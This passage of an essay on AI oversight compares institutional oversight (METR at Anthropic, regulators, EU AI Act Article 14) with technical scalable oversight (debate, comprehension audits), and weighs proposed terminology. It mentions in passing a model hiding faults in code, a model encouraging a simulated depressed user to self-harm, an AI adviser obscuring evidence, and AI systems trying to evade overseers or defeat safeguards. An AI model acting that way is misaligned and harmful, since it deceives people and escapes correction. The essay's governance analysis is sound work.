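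Amodei himself invited the misreading about METR when his September proposal compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Both work among the staff and see things that an annual report would leave out, but the bank supervisor has more power. A public authority sends the supervisor, and the bank can't end the visit. If the supervisor finds a serious problem, the authority can order the bank to fix it, whereas METR can tell the public about it, with some of the evidence removed.

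Gyges (2026) attacked the comparison within days in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small, that its staff are too close to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and the point about authority is correct. Gyges's claim that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight is harder to accept, because METR has since disagreed publicly with Anthropic about its warning threshold.

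The closest thing to a documented misreading is a French headline. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) accurately reported that Anthropic had no veto, but the full headline said the company wouldn't be able to silence the evaluators. Three weeks later, Anthropic removed most of METR's most informative evidence from a report. The headline exaggerated how freely the evaluators could speak, but it didn't present a company's internal monitoring as outside accountability, and there is no evidence that anyone acted on it.

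METR has been trying to prevent the more serious mistake by dispelling the idea that it has official oversight relationships with all the AI companies and would warn everyone if something were badly wrong. In a note on an earlier evaluation for OpenAI, it told readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight that the public could rely on. Transluce similarly says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of oversight. Evaluators wouldn't give these warnings unless they thought the mistake was likely, but the warnings aren't evidence that anyone has made it.

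Better evidence would be a legislator who voted against giving a regulator access to Anthropic because METR was already there. Anthropic isn't publicly asking legislators to conclude that METR's presence makes a regulator's access unnecessary. White told the Commons committee that Amodei had just proposed five principles for AI safety legislation, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. When Byrne's committee learned that METR had seen the evidence, it asked to see it too, rather than treating METR's presence as a reason to leave the matter alone.

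## Has the shared word misdirected research?

A word with two meanings could also mislead researchers. If "oversight" makes a research field seem to cover a problem it doesn't, that problem may get less money and attention. Critics could say that scalable-oversight researchers neglect the question of whom the overseer answers to, that the field's name suggests people are watching when models actually do that work, and that these researchers and those who study reviewers ignore each other's work.

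### Whom does the overseer answer to?

Research on scalable oversight mostly tries to improve the overseer's judgement. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes earlier work, such as debate, as addressing how to oversee a model, and adds the question of when to do it, since oversight takes resources. Neither question is about who the overseer should be or who can correct them.

Several papers show why good judgement may not be enough. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) considers organisations that use a model they don't own. Such an organisation may have a capable monitor but lack the logs the monitor needs. For example, a hospital's software might be able to recognise a dangerous action by an AI agent, but it has nothing to check if the supplier doesn't share the agent's logs. The hospital needs a contract or a law that gives it access.

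*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about responsibility. In its example, a loan-servicing agent proposes freezing customers' accounts, and a reviewer approves the freezes. The reviewer looks at 300 proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Under EU data protection law, the company is still responsible for the freezes, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that it designed its oversight badly.

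Reviewers may also disagree about what they want from the system. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. They noticed that their feedback was contradictory and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can show tutors where they disagree, but that somebody, such as the teaching team, has to decide what the assistant ought to do and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, whichever tutor reads a conversation makes that decision.

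These papers support the complaint without accusing scalable-oversight researchers of neglect. Some of those researchers are also interested in institutions. Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent the scalable-oversight method called debate, is a co-author of *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), which says that AI systems "remain unconstrained by the social norms and institutional structures" of human life. But this passage is about constraints on the model, so it doesn't address the complaint about constraints on the overseer.

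In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask who should judge a debate, comparing people, models, and panels of both. They look for the most accurate judges, but a very accurate judge could still work for a company that nobody holds to account.

The best reply to the complaint is that this is a sensible division of labour. A chemist who develops a better test for lead in drinking water doesn't have to work out who should run the water company. A regulator with every legal power still needs a way to tell whether a model's work is good, so better methods of judging it are useful whoever uses them.

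Researchers also have a practical reason to divide the work, since experiments on judges need questions with verifiable answers. Carro and colleagues plan to study subjective questions separately.

The reply is convincing as long as somebody studies accountability. It also suggests that the word "oversight" isn't the main reason for the gap, because researchers who need questions with right answers would probably leave out accountability whatever their field was called.

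### Are people still watching?

Researchers don't agree on whether scalable oversight involves people. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, April 2025) defines it as the problem of "effectively supplying human feedback" to models that may be superhuman. Engels and colleagues, writing in the same month, define it as "the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones", which doesn't mention people. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows for both with the phrase "a human (or otherwise weak) evaluator".

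That phrase makes no distinction between a person and a weak model, but Carro and colleagues found that debate affected them differently. Their judges read debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the commercial models that judged without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that could be chance. The models were still more accurate than the people after the debates, probably because they already knew many of the answers. So a result about "overseers" may not apply to people if the experiment used models.

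Inside AI companies, people are reading less of what models produce. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all this without understanding the work.

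Selsam clearly knows that he isn't reading the code, so the word "oversight" hasn't misled him, but it is more likely to mislead outsiders. In a 2024 consensus statement, the International Dialogues on AI Safety said that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". An engineer who approved a model's code without reading it might satisfy the approval requirement, much as the lender's clerk might satisfy a rule against fully automated decisions.

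### An oral exam for overseers

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to test whether the people who approve AI-written research understand it. An auditor chooses an important piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and studies the code, experiments and records before telling the team responsible that their work was chosen. Ideally the auditor comes from outside the company but works inside it for months.

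The team then has to attend a meeting, called at too short notice for its members to learn what they should already know. For up to about 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display documents, but not to answer questions. At least one member must be able to answer each important question about the design, the code and the process in depth. The standard for experimental results is a little lower, and nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the industry can.

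| Grade | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Pass | Work continues, perhaps with optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The team must fill a less important gap by a deadline |
| Failure | The company pauses the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fills the gap |

After repeated failures, the company would suspend that unit's right to release anything and withdraw the affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, and the company couldn't punish individuals for a bad result.

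The auditors wouldn't need to examine every project. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.75^17). If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits, so the auditors would also look for warning signs, such as code that nobody has commented on.

This proposal joins the two kinds of oversight. The team oversees the model's work, and the auditor checks whether the team can do so and is allowed to have the work stopped if the team can't. Whether this amounts to institutional oversight depends on who gives the auditor its authority. If the company can end the arrangement, the auditor is in much the same position as METR at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues think that an outside mandate covering all the competing companies would be the strongest protection.

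Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Its main weakness is that people can understand work and still miss its faults. An engineer might explain a new training method very well without noticing a fault that a model had hidden in the code. Bodkin and colleagues present the audits as an early warning and a brake, and accept that audits alone won't make automated research safe.

To show that the problem is real, they analysed code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

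If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the comment rate would fall to 35% of its earlier level, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that they have become lazier. The figures suggest that each line gets less attention, but they don't measure how well anyone understood the code, and companies may review their private code differently.

### Two claims about what is missing

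Bodkin and colleagues say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Taken literally, this goes too far. The 2016 paper they cite on the office-cleaning robot is about people who have time to check only a few of the robot's many attempts. The tutors Faas and colleagues studied had the same problem. They couldn't review all 2,493 interactions as they happened, so they skipped most and read a selection afterwards. Among other changes, Faas and colleagues added a filter that helped tutors choose which conversations to read.

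The claim is more plausible for the code and experiments that automated AI research produces, which is the example Bodkin and colleagues give. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

Researchers once used "scalable" to describe oversight that could cope with having too much to check, but now use it to describe supervising models that outperform people. If they have neglected the first problem, this change may be more to blame than the word "oversight". Researchers who followed the newer definition could have worked on very hard questions while easier work went unchecked. Testing this explanation would require comparing how much research each problem received before and after the definition changed.

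Bodkin and colleagues also say there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a protocol. In 2024 OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code, and said it was beginning to integrate similar models into the process in which people rate outputs for training. This comes close to disproving the claim but doesn't quite do so, because OpenAI was describing work in progress.

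Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles, is a clearer exception if it counts as scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* discusses it as part of the field. Anthropic has used the method to train Claude, so under this broad definition scalable oversight has been in production for years. The claim is much easier to accept under a narrow definition that covers only methods like debate.

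Bodkin and colleagues also describe Anthropic's account of how it develops software, in which automatic reviews check the agents' work and people step in only for exceptions. There is much less public evidence that companies use methods designed to keep a *person's* judgement reliable, which many readers would expect "oversight" to mean.

### What exactly should anyone oversee?

Schwettmann asked what exactly people want to oversee about an AI system, and part of her answer was to divide the work differently between people and models. Transluce's tool Docent turns a rough description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), into detailed criteria, which experts can then check. Transluce also trains "investigator agents" to search for situations in which a model behaves that way. In one case, an agent found that a model would encourage a simulated user with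 depression to self-harm.

Finding a rare failure doesn't show how often it happens, so Transluce also tries to estimate how likely such situations are in real life. It can measure this when it has records of real conversations. It is also building simulated users for comparing models.

In this arrangement, people help decide what counts as bad behaviour, and models do most of the searching for it. Calling this oversight is reasonable, but a hospital that bought such a service should know that perhaps no person has read its patients' conversations with a chatbot.

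Schwettmann also says people find it hard to agree on what sycophancy is. The statistics tutors had similar trouble agreeing when they judged the learning assistant. Clear criteria make such disagreements easier to see, but somebody still needs the authority to settle them, so her question about what to oversee leads back to the question of who decides.

### Do the two fields read each other?

If researchers studying reviewers and those studying scalable oversight ignored each other's work, their papers would rarely cite the same sources. The reference lists of four recent papers are a very small test of this.

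| Paper | Subject | What it cites from the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Scalable oversight | Nothing on automation bias or on human oversight in law |
| Faas and colleagues | Reviewers | A few papers on alignment, but none on scalable oversight |
| Gaube and colleagues | Reviewers | Nothing on scalable oversight |
| *Secure human oversight of AI* | Reviewers | The 2016 paper that introduced scalable oversight |

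The 2016 paper is the only work found in both governance and alignment research. *Secure human oversight of AI* cites it for a different reason, the risk that an AI system might try to evade its overseers.

This proves very little. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum co-wrote all three papers on reviewers, so their reference lists partly reflect what the same two people read. Only one paper comes from the other field, scalable oversight. Even if half the papers in that field cited research on reviewers, one chosen at random would have a 50% chance of citing none.

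Other papers do connect the two fields. Bodkin and colleagues cite research on debate as well as on automation bias and moral crumple zones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies ideas from debate research to people deciding whether to accept a model's answer.

The fields may also study similar problems under different names. Carro and colleagues don't cite research on automation bias, but they do cite psychologists' work on *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls it a challenge for scalable oversight in its full title. These researchers are clearly interested in errors in human judgement, but they have mostly drawn on a different part of psychology from the work on automation bias.

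Each field has findings that the other could use. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one debate. Someone who rates debates for a living might judge thousands, and the tutors' complaints about repetitive work suggest that attention would suffer. The tutors also weren't sure their feedback mattered, because the course team used it to change the assistant only once in three months. An experiment with one debate per person can't detect either problem.

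In the other direction, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a finding by Michael and colleagues that when people questioned a single AI adviser, many of their mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A hospital that trains reviewers to read a model's explanations carefully should know this, because careful reading may not reveal what the model left out.

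Differences in training, journals and conferences are a more likely cause of the separation between the two fields than the shared word. The word is an unlikely cause because somebody who searches for papers on "oversight" should find both fields.

The word may have caused a different problem by leading researchers to cite the other field for something it didn't study. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) argues that human oversight should be a capacity spread throughout society, with people in many roles able to recognise when an AI system needs attention. It says scalable oversight "arises when reflective and ethical capacities are diffused throughout society". To support its case against concentrating oversight in institutions, it cites the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which language models judged debates between other models. That study contains no evidence about how a society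 should share responsibility.

The paper does confuse the two senses of oversight. The damage seems small, because its argument is mainly ethical and doesn't depend on the results of those experiments. But a funder who read it could still conclude that research on debate between models also teaches the public to question AI.

### Tools for regulators and auditors

Some researchers work directly on the connection between the two kinds of oversight. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) defines *technical AI governance* as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The tools can show where rules are needed, inform decisions, and help officials put the rules into practice.

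Bucknall and his colleagues sort the field's problems by what a tool examines (data, computing power, models, or systems in use) and by what it lets somebody do, such as assess a system or verify a claim about it. For example, a company might tell a regulator that it didn't train a model on patients' medical records. Even if the regulator has the legal power to ask, it needs a technical method to check the claim.

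Outside testers have a similar problem. They need to confirm which model they are testing and get enough access without exposing private data or the company's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute ran into part of this problem when it couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Bucknall also describes how little outsiders know. In the version of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index that he showed in May 2025, developers scored an average of 89% for disclosure about their models' capabilities, but 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce those risks, and 15% for the models' effects on the world. Some of these gaps may exist because developers lack the information themselves. A disclosure law wouldn't help much with those gaps, but better ways of measuring a model's effects might.

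Technical AI governance also helps policymakers find out whether what they want is possible. Bucknall's example is watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated material so that software can recognise it. Policymakers promoted the idea although researchers weren't sure that watermarks could survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Rewording a text may be enough to remove its watermark.

Advice has to go in the other direction too. Suppose a legislature wants to regulate only the few most powerful models and identifies them by the computing power used to train them. Engineers can propose several ways to count that computing power, but the choice affects how many companies the law covers, so they need the legislature to tell them whom it wants to regulate.

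## Would more exact terms help?

One way to stop people confusing the two kinds of oversight is to rename one of them. In 2025, Manheim and Homewood proposed defining *control* as operational measures that prevent failures, either built in beforehand or taken while a system is running. They use *oversight* for examining what a system has already done, and for managing or governing it from above. Oversight aims to detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to prevent the next one. They use *supervision* for both control and oversight.

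A software limit that stops a benefits system from cutting anyone's payment by more than half is an example of control, while a monthly meeting where managers review complaints about the system is an example of oversight.

In *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, a post about the paper, Manheim hopes that better standards and rules will make it harder for companies to claim oversight they don't provide.

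### Active and passive oversight

Oversight is active when people examine the system themselves and intervene or fix the problems they find, and passive when they get involved only after an alert, a complaint or an accident.

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active, preventive | Find problems before they do harm | Red-teaming a model before release |
| Active, remedial | Fix failures as the system produces them | An inspector rejecting faulty goods from an automated production line |
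| Passive, remedial | Correct failures afterwards | A bank reversing a fraudulent payment |
| Passive, anticipatory | Give managers a reason to prevent failures | A rule that companies must disclose accidents |
| Passive, non-reactive | Help people learn from failures | Near-miss reports that warn other companies |

Passive oversight can be useful even when it comes too late to prevent harm. If a hospital has to publicly report an accident, its managers have a reason to prevent another, and other hospitals can check whether they have the same problem. Manheim and Homewood therefore see a strong argument against letting companies keep accidents secret.

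The categories are not fully consistent. In anomaly detection, software alerts a person who can then intervene. Manheim and Homewood describe this as passive and preventive, but their diagram shows prevention only under active oversight. They also accept that preventive oversight always needs control, since a person who sees a failure coming must be able to stop it.

### Much of Article 14 becomes control

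Manheim and Homewood classify human-in-the-loop arrangements and shutdown procedures as control. If the EU adopted their terms, it would have to rename much of what Article 14 of the AI Act calls human oversight.

| What Article 14 covers | In the new terms |
|---|---|
| Two people confirming a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Control |
| Stopping the system | Control |
| Overriding an output before it takes effect | Control, or active oversight |
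| Reversing an output afterwards | Remedial oversight |
| Monitoring for anomalies | Oversight, which needs control to prevent harm |

Whether overriding an output counts as oversight or control depends on what the system includes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where a person checks what an automated line produces. If the system is the line alone, the person oversees it from outside. If the system includes the person, it has a human in the loop, which is control. Manheim and Homewood let managers choose where to draw the boundary, but say they should then state clearly how the supervision works and what it should achieve.

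The reviewer at the benefits office is in the same position as the factory inspector. One office could therefore report "control" and another "oversight" even if their procedures were identical, and a regulator comparing them would learn nothing from the labels.

The new terms would also affect alignment research. Manheim and Homewood count training a model on human ratings as control, because it happens before anyone uses the model. Much of the research on scalable oversight would then be about control. But "AI control" already names a field that studies how to stay safe even if a model deliberately tries to defeat its safeguards. "Supervision" already has another meaning too, since the AI Act uses it for the work of regulators.

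People may also keep using the terms in their old senses. A reader who commented on Manheim's post before finishing the paper took its main point to be that meaningful oversight should stop bad behaviour before it happens, which the paper calls control.

### A form for the benefits office

Manheim and Homewood also provide a seven-field form for documenting each method of supervision. The benefits office could fill it in once for its reviewer and once for its auditor.

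| Field | Reviewer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A member of staff checks decisions before they take effect | An outsider checks 200 finished decisions a month, chosen at random |
| Timing and type | During operation; human control | Afterwards; external oversight |
| Risks addressed | Claimants receive wrong decisions | The office doesn't know that its checks miss errors |
| Human involvement | Reads every decision and can change it | Reads the sample and reports on it |
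| Conditions for success | Enough time, access to claimants' files, authority to disagree | A random sample, complete records, independence from the office |
| Ways it can fail | Automation bias, tiredness, mistakes in the files | The sample happens to contain no errors; the office ignores the report |
| Review plan | Every three months, a manager plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches | Every year, a second auditor rechecks some of the decisions |

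The field for conditions is particularly useful because, to fill it in, an office has to work out how much time a reviewer has for each decision. Simply announcing that "a human reviews every decision" doesn't require this. One person who checks 10,000 decisions in a 160-hour working month, for example, has about 58 seconds for each.

Where nobody has a better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the share of cases covered, the share of errors detected in them, and the share of those errors corrected. The reviewer covers every case, detects half of the errors and corrects all of those, and so scores 1 × 0.5 × 1, or 50%. An auditor who detects and corrects every error in a 2% sample scores 0.02 × 1 × 1, or 2%.

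The formula suits the reviewer better than the auditor, because the auditor's main job isn't to correct individual decisions. Anyone using it should therefore read the result alongside the field for risks.

The form has no field for who must act on a finding, or what happens if they don't. This matters little for the reviewer, who can change the decision directly, but it is essential for the auditor, because the office could complete every field honestly and still be free to ignore the auditor's report. A regulator that adopted the form should add this field.

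### Conditions for an effective overseer

Another approach keeps the term "human oversight" and specifies when it works. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They derive from this purpose the four conditions that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* later adopted.

| Condition | Meaning | How the benefits reviewer could fall short |
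|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The override button records an objection, but the payment stops anyway |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | The screen shows the decision but not the claimant's income |
| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it out | After hours of similar cases, the reviewer can't stay attentive |
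| Fitting intentions | Wants to do what the role requires | The reviewer cares more about a target for rejecting claims |

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Those three conditions are also useful for judging who deserves blame when something goes wrong. For example, an employer that gives reviewers too little time to understand their cases can't fairly hold them responsible for the errors they miss.

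The conditions also help find gaps in the law. Article 14 requires that reviewers can interpret a system's output, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention the input. A reviewer might understand what a rejection means but not notice that the system has read a claimant's yearly income as monthly. The article also barely addresses intentions.

Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers may pay more attention if they have to justify their decisions. But if reviewers must file a report every time they override the system, they may let doubtful outputs through when they can't think of a good explanation.

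This approach removes the confusion between having a reviewer and having an effective one. It doesn't separate reviewers from regulators, because an inspector could also meet all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that their account is less helpful for deciding whether something counts as human oversight at all.

### Layers around the reviewer

Gaube and colleagues place the reviewer within a larger structure of staff, management, organisations, regulators and government, an idea they take from Jens Rasmussen's work on analysing accidents. Within an organisation, they separate the task the AI system helps with from the oversight of that task. They divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. People in each layer monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene, and can pass problems to another layer.

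One worked example is software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 based on recorded interviews. The software first transcribes what applicants say. Its transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores.

| Layer | Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Warnings about sound quality and transcription errors | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
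| Systemic | Technician | Accuracy and fairness measures across many applicants | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Decide whether they amount to unfairness, stop the scoring, suggest solutions |

When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for this case, they noticed that two people formally had oversight duties and that each might leave a problem to the other. They probably would not have noticed this from a definition alone.

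The layers show whether someone is checking one decision or the whole system, but they are less clear about whether that person is independent. The compliance officer works for the employer, so the employer can choose, pay and perhaps dismiss the person who decides whether the employer has been unfair. The surrounding structure includes regulators, but the template focuses on the organisation's own staff.

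| Proposal | Confusion it removes | Confusion it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Homewood | Preventing a failure or discovering it later | "Oversight" still covers both testing a model and regulating a company |
| Sterz and colleagues | Having a reviewer or having an effective one | Reviewers and regulators can meet the same conditions |
| Gaube and colleagues | Checking one decision or a whole system | A company's own compliance staff can look like independent scrutiny |

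None of the three proposals fully separates institutional oversight from technical oversight. They don't fail on their own terms, though, because each deals with a different problem.

### Objections to new terms

Context often makes new terms unnecessary, as it does in Article 14. It helps less when people take a word from one setting to another, and "control" can then be as ambiguous as "oversight". *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compares two Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. In r/openclaw, human control mostly means permissions, resource limits and ways to contain failures. In r/moltbook, it has more to do with legitimacy, including whether agents seem too human and whom people should trust or hold responsible. If a developer responded to r/moltbook's worries by tightening permissions, that probably wouldn't satisfy anyone there.

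A broad word can also help people agree. States kept "oversight" in the Council of Europe's convention on AI after dropping the plainer right to human review. They may not have been able to agree on anything more exact, and each can add detail in its own laws. But such an agreement covers less than it seems to, because a state can sign without accepting a duty that others think the word includes.

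Sterz and colleagues defend some vagueness because different systems need different kinds of oversight. A factory robot may need a stop button, while software that assesses university applications may need only a person who can disregard its recommendations. This is a good reason for a law to leave open how much oversight it requires, but not who oversees whom. For example, a law can require that a trained person be able to overrule a system without specifying how long the training should take.

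Established legal terms are hard to change. To rename human oversight in the AI Act, the EU would have to revise every language version and the guidance that depends on them. A replacement such as "human control" might also overstate the reviewer's role, since a reviewer who misses half of the errors has only limited control over the results.

A technical standard can add precision without a new law. According to DIN, the draft European standard on human oversight provides terminology as well as requirements. DIN's table of contents for the draft has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, but the draft keeps "human oversight" as the general term. Adding specific terms under the general one seems better than renaming the whole subject. But a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, so Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will still have to decide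 whether a company's oversight is effective.

The most serious problem is that new definitions conflict with one another. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats control as one component of oversight, while Manheim and Homewood treat the two as separate. Baum and Laux define human oversight by whether a person can correct a process that would otherwise run without them.

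| Activity | Manheim and Homewood | Baum and Laux | Data & Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits before the system runs | Control | Can be human oversight, if the person goes on revising the limits | Oversight, called "steering" |
| Watching a system and stopping it | Control | Human oversight, if the person is properly prepared | Oversight |
| Examining afterwards what it did | Oversight | Can be human oversight, if it affects later decisions | Oversight, called "post-hoc auditing" |

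Somebody who learned one set of definitions could easily misread a paper that used another. Manheim and Homewood are aware of the danger and cite a well-known comic in which people invent a standard to replace 14 competing ones and end up with 15.

For most purposes, a plain description works better than a new term. Readers are unlikely to mistake "a trained clerk can cancel a decision before it goes out" for an inspection, and they don't have to learn a definition first. Specialists who write standards or compare many systems still need exact categories, but they should define them each time.

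### Why each kind needs the other

Exact terms can distinguish the two kinds of oversight, but in practice each depends on the other. Regulators need technical evidence because they can't respond to failures that nobody has detected. Manheim and Homewood warn that companies have an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them. Suppose two benefits offices each make 100 serious errors. One finds and reports 80 of them, and the other only 10. A regulator that punished offices by the number of reported errors would punish the more careful office more heavily. To avoid this, the regulator needs to know how good each office is at finding errors.

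Records can also hide a system's mistakes. Manheim and Homewood mention predictive policing, in which software predicts where crime will happen. If the police send more officers to a neighbourhood because of a prediction, they will probably record more crime there. A regulator that compared the predictions with police records could then conclude that the software was accurate even if it wasn't. The regulator would need someone with the technical skill to notice the problem and find better evidence, such as a survey of victims.

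Technical overseers, in turn, need somebody to decide what they should enforce. Suppose the technician in the hiring example finds that applicants whose first language isn't English score 8 points lower on average. The technician replaces the automatic transcripts with accurate ones, and the gap falls to 3 points. The technician now knows that transcription errors caused 5 points of the gap, but still doesn't know whether the employer may use scores with a 3-point gap, or whether software should score interviews at all. Manheim and Homewood say that better oversight can't resolve questions like the last one, which need a wider discussion in society.

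The condition of fitting intentions can't supply the answer either. It requires overseers to want what their role demands, so somebody has to define the role. Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict that can arise when a hiring manager also has to prevent unfairness. The manager's ordinary job is to invite only the best candidates, but correcting an unfair result may require inviting people who appear less suitable. If the employer rewards only the ordinary job, the manager has little reason to do the other one well.

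Someone also has to check the overseers. The independent overseer that Baum and Laux suggest would help with the hiring manager, but not with an employer that doesn't want to find discrimination. Manheim and Homewood argue that developers alone can't define what counts as sufficient oversight and that outsiders must be able to review it. In the hiring case, a regulator could set a maximum gap and forbid the employer to use the scores until it met the limit. The regulator would need the technician's figures to enforce this, so it might first have to order the employer to collect them.
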